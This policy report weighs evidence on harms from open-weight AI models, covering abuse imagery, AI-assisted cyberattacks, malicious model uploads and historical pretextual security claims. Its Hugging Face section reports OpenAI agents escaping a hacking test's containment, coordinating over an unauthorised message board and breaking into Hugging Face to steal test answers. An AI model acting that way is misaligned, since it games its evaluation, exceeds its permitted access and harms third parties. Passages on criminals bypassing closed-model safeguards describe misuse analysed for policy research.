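This is good evidence about people who frequent such forums, but they are unusually careful about anonymity. A teenager who uses a "nudify" app, which turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude, doesn't choose the model. The app's operator does, and may run an open-weight model or pay for a closed one. The foundation's chief executive, Kerry Smith, also complains that some services have launched image tools without adequate safeguards, so a closed model won't necessarily refuse such requests.

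For the forum users, a closed model would be a poor substitute even if its filters sometimes failed, because they fear that the company keeps records. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the open image generators of 2021 and 2022 as a marked step beyond older face-swapping programs, because people without technical skill could misuse them too. Both points support the "considerable" marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found for image generators in 2024.

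It is harder to tell how much harm each new open release adds, because offenders already have the earlier generators. The strongest evidence of added harm is the rise in videos. Developers released several open video models in 2025, and analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation saw offenders start using them immediately. The foundation says only that these models "may" have contributed to the increase, because its totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. A few large collections could account for many of the 3,443 videos.

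The change in quality is harder to attribute to looking in new places. The first fully synthetic videos that analysts saw, in 2024, were jerky and easy to recognise, whereas those of 2025 showed several people moving realistically through different scenes. Closed video models may have produced some of the 2025 videos, but probably not most, because offenders fear cloud services.

All of this concerns image and video generators. It gives a government a reason to look closely at the next open video model, but it is little help in judging whether a language model that writes code will lead to more hacking.

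### Attacks on computer systems

Most of the public evidence about AI in real cyberattacks comes from companies that sell closed models. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes several groups using Google's closed model Gemini. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, an anonymous reference page on ai-era.pages.dev, recounts a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group linked to China used Claude Code against about 30 targets.

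Some recorded cases involve open-weight models too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported that attackers had sent government bodies a malicious program called LameHug. The program used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands to run on victims' machines.

The table shows how investigators knew which model attackers had used.

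| Incident | Model | How investigators knew |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against about 30 targets | Claude, closed | Anthropic runs the service |
| Search for flaws in routers and other devices | Gemini, closed | Google runs the service |
| PromptSpy, a malicious program for Android phones | Gemini, closed | The program contains the model's name |
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder, open-weight | The program contacted a website hosting the model |
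| Attack code for getting past two-step login | Unknown | The style of the code suggested that AI had helped |
| Xanthorox, an AI service sold to criminals | Commercial models | Google examined the service |

LameHug sent its requests to an open-weight model, Qwen, through Hugging Face's hosting service, which left a trail. If its developers had run Qwen on their own server, investigators would have found it harder to tell which model wrote the commands. The model also seems to have mattered little, since the commands collected information about the computer and copied documents, and a competent programmer could have written them in advance.

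The attack on two-step login was more serious. Criminals planned to use a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool against many victims at once, until Google Threat Intelligence Group warned the tool's maker. Google had high confidence that AI had helped find and exploit the flaw, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. The clues are not enough to tell whether they used another closed model or an open one, so neither side in the dispute can fairly cite this case as evidence.

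Criminals' descriptions of their tools are also unreliable. The sellers of Xanthorox advertised it as an independent model, but Google found that it relied on commercial models with their safeguards bypassed. A researcher who believed the advertisement might have blamed an open-weight model.

Google also found that attackers used closed models anonymously by buying access through resellers and writing programs that opened new accounts as companies closed the old ones. Account bans did not keep these attackers out. They would have had less reason to go to this trouble if free open-weight models had served them equally well, which suggests that in early 2026 many attackers still found closed models more useful or more convenient. But Google published its findings in May, before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so attackers' preferences may have changed.

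It is often unclear whether AI changed the outcome, whichever model attackers used. Google says attackers, like other users, most often use language models for research and help with problems. It had seen no breakthrough from AI in propaganda. By contrast, the account of the Mexican breach describes one person using two AI platforms to attack nine government targets in about seven weeks, work that would previously have needed a team. Gambit Security reconstructed the attack from materials the attacker had left, which is one way to identify models without relying on the companies that sell them.

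### The break-in at Hugging Face

Few AI incidents have as many first-hand accounts as the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI published another five days later. METR then sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board.

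According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym without their usual safeguards. The test gave them no direct access to the internet, so they found an unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages and used it to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run their code. From there they collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend.

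The attack therefore happened, and the models carried out nearly all of it. But OpenAI had never published the weights of these models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and no criminal was involved. The incident shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent harm if the developer fails to contain its own models. Nobody knows whether the open-weight models of the time could have done the same. Kimi K3 failed to gain full control through any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, which suggests that they would have struggled.

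The incident also shows how easily a record can go wrong. On 16 July, Hugging Face had a full log of the attack but could not tell whether the attacker had used a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. If OpenAI had not come forward, the attack might have remained in the "unknown" row, or some people might have assumed the model was open.

Hugging Face's statement also confirms that its staff turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after closed models blocked their requests, and that they did in hours what would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reports that the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused "a large part of that work", which means the closed models did some of it.

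A policymaker should judge this benefit by the same standard as a harm, and ask whether a closed model could have served as well. OpenAI later let Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. If Hugging Face had arranged that access beforehand, a closed model might have done the analysis. But the stolen credentials would not have stayed on Hugging Face's own machines, and the company described keeping them there as a second advantage of GLM-5.2. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, nonetheless wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run themselves.

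### Why closed models dominate the attack record

A company that runs a closed model can read suspicious requests, link them to an account and publish what it finds. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer doesn't see the requests. Investigators have to find the computer, recover the attacker's files or recognise the model from traces in the attack. A list of known attacks will therefore overrepresent closed models, even if attackers use both kinds equally.

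Closed-model companies miss some misuse and choose which cases to publish. A company may describe attackers it has banned to show that it is vigilant, or withhold a case to avoid the embarrassment of admitting that its model helped an attacker. Unpublished cases make the closed model look safer than it was.

The record of abuse images may instead overstate open models' share of misuse, because analysts learn about offenders' tools largely from forums where people share open models and discuss how to use them. Someone who misuses a closed service has no reason to post there. Policymakers therefore cannot correct every record of misuse by the same amount or in the same direction.

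### What a year without known cases can prove

Suppose investigators trace no attacks to open-weight models in a year. How reassuring this is depends on what share of such attacks they would normally identify. If they identify one in ten, they have a 0.9 chance of missing any given attack and a 0.9ᴺ chance of missing all N attacks.

| Attacks that year with open-weight models | Chance that investigators identify none |
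|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 30 | 4% |

If investigators identify one attack in ten, the chance that they identify none in a year falls below the usual 5% cut-off at 29 attacks. A year with none identified is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with nearly 30 attacks. When the share identified is low, dividing three by that share approximates this upper limit, giving 30 attacks at one in ten and 300 at one in a hundred.

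Suppose closed-model companies catch half of the attacks made with their services and report 12 in one year. The true number of attacks with closed models is then probably about 24. The published record would show 12 attacks with closed models and none with open ones, even if attackers had used open models more often.

A year without known cases is compatible with 30 hidden attacks, but also with none, so someone who claims there were many needs other evidence. Such a year does count slightly in favour of open weights, since it is about three times as likely if there were no attacks as if there were ten. If investigators could identify half of all such attacks, a year without known cases would be about a thousand times as likely with no attacks as with ten, and would be strong evidence.

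The calculation also assumes that investigators have a separate chance of identifying each attack. If one gang carries out 20 attacks with the same model, investigators may identify all 20 or none, depending on whether they seize its computers, so a year without known cases proves even less.

The one-in-ten rate is invented, but governments could estimate the real rate. Security teams could use open-weight models to attack companies that had agreed to be attacked, and see how often investigators who had not been told could name the model. Police could also record which models they find on seized computers, and abuse-image analysts could publish a tally of the models named in the files they examine.

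Total harm is easier to count, because a hospital notices when criminals lock its records, whichever model they used. If few attacks of a given kind succeed in a year, open-weight models cannot have caused many successful attacks of that kind. Even when the number rises sharply, investigators still have to find out how much AI contributed and whether the models had open weights.

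## What malicious uploads to model hubs show

Security companies regularly report "malicious" or "unsafe" models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub. These words cover two different dangers. Some uploads carry hostile code that runs on the computer of whoever loads them and harms that person. Others are working models that someone has altered to help users harm other people, for instance by making sexual images of a particular person.

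### How a model file can attack its user

Model weights are numbers and can't make a computer do anything by themselves, but developers have to save them in a file. Many use pickle, a format from the programming language Python that can hold instructions as well as numbers. A program that opens a pickle file carries out those instructions, so whoever made the file can make the user's computer send out its passwords or give a stranger control.

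A malicious upload doesn't need to contain a working model. In March 2026, someone posted what looked like a version of the language model Qwen2, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes, when its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) found that the file contained a single command, which gave an outsider control of any machine that loaded it.

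Attackers taint ordinary software in the same way, and far more often. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counts 171,592 malicious packages in 2025 on npm, a library of code for JavaScript programmers, and 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face figure doesn't show what a model's abilities let people do, just as the npm figure doesn't show what JavaScript lets people do.

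Attackers can disguise a malicious file as any model, weak or capable, so a ban on capable open-weight models would leave them plenty of others to imitate. A ban might also help attackers if people who wanted a banned model began downloading copies from strangers. Malicious files are still a risk of sharing weights, because someone who uses a closed model through a website doesn't open a model file.

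### What the scans counted

Published scans have found anything from one suspect model in 27 to one in about 7,800, mainly because they count different things.

In January 2024, Protect AI, a company that sells a model scanner, reported that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models used functions that can run code. Legitimate models use such functions too, but Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) described the same 3,354 as having "malicious code". Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had found "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, and explains that its scanner treats the ability to run code as unsafe "regardless of intent". That rule is sensible for a cautious bank, but it means the total can't be used as a count of attacks.

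Academic researchers have checked more carefully what the flagged files do. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 705,991 models and identified 91 as malicious. Their filter most often flagged a common Python function, which appeared 3,775 times in models, and they found no attack that used it. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) recorded what 12,973 model files did as they loaded. Their tool flagged 86, of which 14 were malicious. They also checked 383 randomly chosen models by hand and found nothing malicious.

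Ali and Case ran models uploaded in spring 2026 and watched for harmful actions. They found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face and none among 40,000 on ModelScope and Kaggle.

| Scan | Examined | Counted | Share | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, January 2024 | Over 400,000 models | 3,354 | 0.8% | Models able to run code |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 | 3.7% | Models with an "unsafe/suspicious" issue |
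| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 705,991 models | 91 | 0.013% | Malicious code, including some tests |
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | 12,973 files | 14 | 0.11% | Malicious code, including some tests |
| Ali and Case, 2026 | 105,000 models | 41 | 0.039% | Harmful actions, including many tests |

Most scanner flags are false alarms. JFrog (2025) examined the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" after scanning their pickle files, and judged more than 96% of them harmless. JFrog was promoting its own scanner and had reason to make the existing one look bad, but independent evidence supports its finding. Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 models, and together these flagged 565, only eight of which were malicious.

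### Tests, downloads and victims

A malicious file may still be a researcher's test. Of the 41 malicious files that Ali and Case found, 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and one account posted nine of those. Thirty-five of the 41 had no downloads, and the other six had 424 in total.

Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 malicious models as real-world malware. One was the fake Qwen2, which people or programs downloaded 108 times in three days. The other gathered information about the victim's computer and sent it to an outside server, but had no recorded downloads. Ali and Case kept scanning until 19 August, examining 224,164 models and finding 105 more malicious ones, and again classed two as real-world malware.

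Earlier counts also included many tests. In early 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 models with "real, harmful payloads", but also said that most "malicious" payloads came from researchers and bounty hunters, whom companies pay to report flaws. Of the 14 files Casey and colleagues found, one only printed "pwnd!" and another listed the files in a folder, though nine would have given an outsider control of the computer. ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two malicious models in early 2025 and thought they looked like tests of a new technique.

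The companies that publish these counts may also be adding to them. Protect AI has used its bounty programme to ask researchers for reports of flaws in model files since October 2024, and had received over 200 by the following April. Some of those researchers probably posted their examples on Hugging Face, where the next scan would count them.

A model uploaded as a test can be dangerous to a stranger who loads it, and the uploader's intent is sometimes unclear. One model that JFrog examined connected victims' computers to an address on a South Korean research network, which suggests that a researcher made it. JFrog let a similar model connect from a decoy computer containing fake secrets, but nobody sent any commands, and the connection ended after a day. Users had reported another model from the same account as dangerous, and JFrog took this as a sign that the model had affected those users.

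Nobody has published a count of people harmed by hostile model files. One may not exist, since a person whose password is stolen has little chance of tracing the theft to a model downloaded weeks earlier. The best-documented victim of a hostile upload is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped agents broke into in July 2026, starting with a malicious dataset.

### How a large count can be a tiny share

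The 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face are a very small share of the uploads they examined:

41 / 105,000 ≈ 0.039%, or about one in 2,560.

The two cases of real-world malware amount to one in 52,500 models. JFrog reports that users added 1.4 million models to Hugging Face in 2025. At the same rates, that many uploads would include about 550 malicious models, 27 of them real malware. A headline about 550 malicious models would be accurate even though more than 99.9% of uploads would be clean. The estimate of 550 is close to the 495 that JFrog counted, so JFrog's count may also include a large share of tests.

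The estimate of 27 is based on only two cases, so it could easily be as low as 3 or as high as 96. Ali and Case's method also missed three of the eight malicious models among the 10,000 that they checked with other scanners. If it misses the same share elsewhere, the true numbers are about 60% higher than these estimates.

Even if only a small share of uploads are malicious, they can do a lot of damage because the number of victims depends on downloads. In May 2026, someone copied the page for OpenAI's Privacy Filter and added a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The fake became the top trending item on Hugging Face and showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). HiddenLayer, which also sells AI security, considered the download count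 "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the page, 657 had names that followed two simple patterns, as if generated by a program.

If 99% of those downloads were fake and one in ten of the real downloaders ran the program, there would have been 2,440 real downloads and 244 infected computers, from one upload among more than a million that year. The percentages are invented, but even under these cautious assumptions, this upload would have done more harm than the 35 malicious models that nobody downloaded.

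### Models altered to depict real people

The second kind of malicious upload is better evidence about open weights, because people make these models by fine-tuning an image generator whose weights they can download. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 models tuned to depict identifiable people on Hugging Face and another hub, Civitai, with most on Civitai. Women were the subjects of 96% of the models. The targets ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

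People had downloaded these deepfake models almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. The 41 hostile files that Ali and Case found averaged ten downloads each. The comparison is loose, because the deepfake models could have been online for two years or more, while most of the hostile files had been up for less than three weeks. Still, the deepfake models clearly had an audience, which most of the hostile files lacked.

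The Oxford figures measure supply and interest, not the amount of abuse. Hawkins and colleagues relied on the hubs' descriptions of the models, many of which indicated that the models were meant for making sexual images without consent. Other models may have produced harmless pictures of film stars. One person can also download hundreds of models, or download one and never use it, but someone else can make thousands of images with a model they downloaded once.

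The hubs' rules already prohibited many of these models. Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from its card payment processors. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people that had been on Civitai. The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but many remained available.

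Like the records of abuse images, this evidence is about image generators, not language models. Hubs can also act against the altered models without any new restriction on weights.

### What a hub can do

Safer file formats remove much of the danger from hostile files. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores only a model's numbers, with no instructions to run. Casey and colleagues point out that it cannot save a model's design or the state of unfinished training, so some developers still need other formats. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) found that 21% of models with at least 1,000 downloads a month came only as pickle files. These included more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. A hub that banned pickle now would block many popular and legitimate models.

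Kellas and colleagues propose keeping pickle but limiting each file to the functions its type of model needs. In the test that Ali and Case report, this restriction blocked all 84 malicious models but also rejected 51 of 252 harmless ones. Neither a safer format nor this restriction would have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, because its instructions told users to run a separate program.

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the hub scans every file whenever it changes and warns users about unsafe ones. The scanner had fully flagged six of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case examined, and partly flagged one more. This is a poor result, but many of the files were posted to test scanners, so ordinary attacks may be easier to catch.

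Detection also achieves little if the file stays up. In September 2026, at least four months after they were uploaded, 29 of the 41 were still on Hugging Face. One of them was the real-world malware that sent out information about victims' computers, even though the hub's own scanner had flagged it.

People learn to ignore warnings that are often false. In March 2025, more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face carried a "suspicious" label, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, according to JFrog. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found that public code on GitHub referred to 22% of 16,977 models flagged in Protect AI's database. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a sign of widespread exposure. It may also show that many of the flagged models are harmless and useful, since the database flags models for being able to run code, whatever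 the code is for.

Signing would help with impostors. A developer uses a secret key to attach a code to a file, and anyone can then check that the file came from the holder of that key and hasn't been changed since. A user who checked would have discovered that OpenAI had not signed the fake Privacy Filter. But signing helps only if someone checks, and Nguyen and colleagues found no sign of such checks in any of the recurring patterns of code they studied. Hubs could check signatures themselves and display the results, but a valid signature only identifies the publisher, who may still be dishonest.

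Identity checks on uploaders would make it harder to create hundreds of fake accounts or to return under a new name after a ban. But they would also deter people with good reasons to publish anonymously, and criminals could pass them with stolen identities. A hub could limit the burden by checking only accounts whose models are about to reach a large audience. The fake Privacy Filter would have met that condition within hours.

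Fast removal works well against malicious files because the people who might download them don't want them, so few will look for another copy once a file is gone. Hugging Face removed the two models ReversingLabs reported less than 24 hours after the report.

Models altered for abuse are harder to deal with. A model tuned to depict a classmate can be in a safe format, contain no hostile code and carry a valid signature, and its users will ignore any warning. Hubs are left with identity checks and removal, and removal from one hub sends uploaders to another. Hubs could share a list of removed files to catch exact copies, but an uploader can get past it by changing the file slightly or by training a new model in about 15 minutes.

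## Past cases where security arguments protected incumbents

A security claim can be mistaken, unsupported or pretextual. Suppose a taxi company asks a city to ban bicycle couriers, saying that they injure pedestrians. The claim is mistaken if accident records show that couriers injure nobody. It is unsupported if the company has only a few anecdotes, even if couriers are dangerous. It is pretextual if the company's emails show that it wanted the couriers' customers and used pedestrian safety as an excuse. A pretextual claim can still be true, because couriers might be injuring people without anyone at the company knowing or caring.

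A critic needs facts about the danger itself to show that a company's security claim is mistaken, but can show that it is unsupported just by comparing the company's evidence with the restriction it wanted. Proving pretext requires finding out why the company acted, usually from internal documents, sworn testimony or rules that it applies to rivals but not to itself. Profit alone doesn't prove pretext, because a company can also profit from a warning it sincerely believes.

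### AT&T's ban on outside devices

Before 1956, AT&T had a monopoly on American long-distance calls, and on local service in areas with over 80% of the country's telephones. Oakes (1983) described in an appeals court ruling, *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, how AT&T also kept a monopoly on telephone sets and office switchboards by cutting off customers who attached anyone else's equipment. Regulators approved of this because telephones send electrical signals into the network, and faulty ones might disrupt it.

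The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. It sent no signals. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. AT&T told sellers and users that its rules forbade the device, and some distributors stopped selling it. In December 1948, the manufacturer complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies.

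The telephone companies' only claim of physical harm was that the clumsy cup would cause people to leave the phone off the hook more often. The FCC called this "largely conjectural" but still dismissed the complaint against the companies in 1955, objecting that a caller who pressed the cup against their face could sound up to 13 decibels quieter, leaving the listener about a twentieth of the sound power.

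*Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (Bazelon, 1956) overturned the FCC's decision on appeal. Judge Bazelon, who wrote the ruling, pointed out that callers could muffle their voices just as much by cupping a hand over the mouthpiece, and that only the two people on the call would notice. He found nothing in the FCC's findings to support its conclusion that the device harmed the telephone system.

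AT&T's claim was unsupported, but the court did not consider whether AT&T believed it. The case took nearly eight years, including more than four between the last hearing and the FCC's decision. Judge Bazelon thought it inherently unfair that AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while its rival had to wait for permission.

In 1957, the FCC ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not harm AT&T's staff, its equipment or other people's service. AT&T's rewritten rules still banned devices that connected other communication systems to the network. One of these was the Carterfone, which the Texas inventor Thomas Carter began selling in 1959. An operator placed a telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle, and the device relayed the call to someone with a two-way radio, such as a worker in the field.

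An FCC examiner found that the Carterfone had no material adverse effect on the telephone system, and the only problem on record was one trivial incident. AT&T argued more broadly that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part. It also warned that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete.

Writing for the FCC in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Johnson (1968) rejected both arguments. He wrote that AT&T could set technical standards for outside devices and revise them whenever it improved the network, and that suppliers would then have to keep up. The FCC struck down the whole ban because applying the ruling to the Carterfone alone would have forced the maker of every other device to bring its own case.

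AT&T's rules wrongly treated the Carterfone as a danger. AT&T may not have known that the device was harmless, but Johnson considered this irrelevant because the company had banned such devices whether or not they did any harm. The Supreme Court of California later interpreted the decision as requiring a company that wanted to ban a device to show that the device harmed the network or probably would, not just that it might.

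### The box that AT&T required

In October 1968, after the Carterfone decision, AT&T proposed a rule requiring customers to connect outside equipment through a protective device that AT&T would design, install and charge for. AT&T proposed this instead of adopting technical standards, and the FCC let the rule take effect without approving it.

AT&T was right that some outside equipment could do harm. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) found that uncontrolled connections would expose the network to hazards such as dangerous voltages and excessively strong signals. But the panel concluded that a properly enforced programme of certified equipment could prevent such harm as well as AT&T's protective boxes could. This conclusion can't easily be attributed to AT&T's rivals, because the panel included an assistant vice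 president of AT&T and a vice president of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

The evidence of actual harm was much weaker, and AT&T later conceded that it had no statistically meaningful data on it. AT&T hoped to reverse the Carterfone decision and supplied data on 1,523 problems with customers' own equipment. The resulting study, published in April 1973, concluded that such equipment had damaged the quality of telephone service, but the national association of state regulators held off drawing conclusions. Five weeks later, the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications. AT&T's telephones also broke down, so counting faults in customers' equipment could not show that other companies' telephones were worse.

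In 1975 and 1976, the FCC replaced the compulsory boxes with a registration programme. A manufacturer registered each model by showing that it met technical specifications, and customers could then plug it in directly. The telephone companies had to register their own models too. Anyone who found registration too burdensome could keep using the boxes.

The telephone companies challenged the programme in court, by then largely on economic grounds. They said that high prices for business equipment kept household bills low, and that competition would end this subsidy. The Fourth Circuit upheld the programme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). It noted that the companies had always said they supplied the boxes at cost, so losing the income from them would do no net damage.

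One judge dissented, citing the state regulators' estimate that open connection could cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. He thought the FCC should have investigated the figure, though he did not vouch for it. The effect on household bills was a legitimate concern, but it was unrelated to protecting the network from harm.

The strongest evidence of pretext came from a lawsuit by Litton, which had sold office telephone systems. Litton argued that AT&T had required the boxes and fought certification standards to drive competitors out of the market. AT&T replied that it had acted on very short notice, that enforcing standards against its rivals might have broken competition law, and that badly installed equipment could do damage even if its design met a standard.

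The jury sided with Litton. According to Oakes's summary, the jury found that AT&T knew all along that the boxes were unnecessary and defended them in bad faith to exclude competitors. The trial judge, Conner (1983), put the 1981 judgment at $276,774,729. The appeals court upheld it in 1983, though it had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton.

AT&T was right that uncontrolled connections could damage the network, but a jury found that it had acted in bad faith when it insisted on its own boxes as the remedy. A policymaker who accepts that a danger is real still has to ask whether a less restrictive rule would deal with it. In this dispute, a court upheld the less restrictive rule about 28 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint.

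### Manufacturers and independent repair

Makers of phones, appliances and other products have long restricted who can repair them, for example by refusing to sell spare parts or by gluing in batteries. This pushes customers to use the manufacturers' own repair services or buy a new product. Manufacturers told the US Federal Trade Commission that the restrictions prevented injuries and protected customers' data. They warned that an untrained repairer might start a fire by damaging a lithium battery, or copy private photographs from a phone.

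The Commission held a workshop on these claims in July 2019 and reported to Congress in May 2021. It found "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' justifications. It had no empirical evidence that independent shops were more or less likely than authorised ones to misuse customers' data. A dishonest employee can copy photographs at either kind of shop, so the possibility of theft at an independent one doesn't show that the restriction makes customers safer.

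Most of the manufacturers' claims were unsupported. The Commission assessed their evidence but not their motives, so it is wrong to cite its report as proof that they lied, as some people do. Some of the dangers are real, since damaged batteries do burn people. But manufacturers can reduce that danger by publishing instructions and selling safe parts instead of refusing to help outside repairers.

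In July 2021, the Federal Trade Commission voted unanimously to step up enforcement against illegal repair restrictions. Several states, including New York, Minnesota and California, later passed laws requiring manufacturers of many electronic products to supply parts, tools and manuals.

### Apple's limits on outside payments

Apple normally takes a 30% commission on digital goods sold inside iPhone apps. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued over this and other rules. In 2021, a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let Apple keep requiring its own payment system for purchases inside apps. But she ordered it to let developers include links and buttons that sent customers elsewhere to pay.

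Apple announced its new rules in January 2024. It would charge 27% on purchases customers made within seven days of following a link. Developers also had to pay for payment processing, which Apple knew would cost them more than 3%. If processing cost 5%, a developer would pay $3.20 in total on a $10 sale through a link, compared with $3 on a sale through Apple. Apple also kept links off the pages where people make purchases, banned ordinary-looking buttons, and showed a warning to everyone who followed a link.

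Apple said its restrictions on links protected users' privacy and security. On 30 April 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers held the company in contempt for disobeying her order and found that its security reasons were a pretext. Apple (2026) reprinted her decision and the appeals court's in its petition to the Supreme Court.

Gonzalez Rogers's clearest finding of pretext concerned where links could appear. Apple executive Phil Schiller had testified that a link next to Apple's payment button would increase the risk of fraud. But Apple checked and approved every link before it appeared, and the link would lead to the same website wherever the developer put it. When pressed, Schiller said that customers might confuse the two ways of paying. Gonzalez Rogers replied that confusion is not a security risk. She also noted that none of Apple's documents from the time mentioned the supposed danger.

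The lack of documents was stronger evidence here than it often is, because Apple had recorded its other reasons in detail. Its staff had estimated that free, restricted links would cost it hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, while a 27% commission with few restrictions would cost tens of millions. Apple then combined the commission with the restrictions. Staff had also calculated how many customers would have to abandon an outside purchase before links stopped being worthwhile for developers.

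The appeals court considered the restrictions on links together and saw no clear error in the finding that Apple's privacy and security reasons were pretextual. For example, it noted that an Apple witness could think of no reason for the ban on ordinary buttons except to stifle competition. It also noted that Apple had called it dangerous for links to carry information about the user, yet allowed such links for other purposes.

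Apple's warning screen told customers that the company was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web. Internal messages showed that staff chose the words "external website" because they sounded scary, and that they discussed how to make the screen even scarier. Apple did not require this warning in apps that sold physical goods, on which it took no commission.

Some accounts overstate these findings. Neither court found that all of Apple's security measures were pretexts, and both allowed a neutral message telling customers that they were leaving the app. Gonzalez Rogers also called a consultant's report on the 27% commission a sham, because Apple had settled on the rate about six months before the report's date, but that finding concerned Apple's reasons for the price, not security. The appeals court also held that Apple's security reasons were irrelevant to whether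 it had disobeyed the order, so the contempt ruling did not depend on them.

The evidence came out because the judge ordered Apple to hand over its documents. At the first hearing, in May 2024, Apple's witnesses presented its official reasons. The internal discussions emerged only at a second hearing in February 2025, after Apple had withdrawn or lost most of its claims that the documents were legally privileged. A policymaker relying on Apple's public statements would not have seen those discussions.

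The appeals court upheld the contempt ruling on 11 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025). The court required Apple to let developers make their links as prominent as its own payment option, but it overturned a complete ban on commissions for outside purchases and told Gonzalez Rogers to work out what Apple could charge. In May 2026, Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the decision, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *9th U.S. Circuit Court of Appeals upheld contempt ruling* (2026).

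The Supreme Court agreed on 30 June to hear Apple's appeal on only one question, whether a court can punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention the conduct at issue (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). The justices will hear arguments in January 2027 (AppleInsider, *Supreme Court won't hear Apple & Epic's case until January 2027*, 2026). Levytam reported in late November that Spotify and Microsoft were also supporting Epic (*32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*, 2026). Apple could win this appeal and escape the contempt ruling without showing that its security reasons were genuine.

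### Encryption exports and locked phones

Security claims can also benefit government agencies by bringing them new powers or preserving old ones. In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. Officials argued that foreign governments and criminals could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors, while the intelligence agencies hoped to keep reading foreign messages.

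Exporters could generally get permission to sell software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and an attacker can try them all. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find one in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computers about 65,000 times as long.

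Much of the officials' evidence was secret. Most members of a National Research Council committee received classified briefings, and in 1996 the committee concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended relaxing the controls but not abolishing them. By then, people outside the United States could get strong encryption from foreign companies or download PGP, an American program that had been circulating online since 1991.

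Officials were right that encryption would make spying harder, but they mistakenly thought export controls could keep it out of foreign hands. In January 2000, the government allowed companies to export most strong encryption products after a review. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick some web browsers and servers into using the weak keys that the 1990s rules had required for export.

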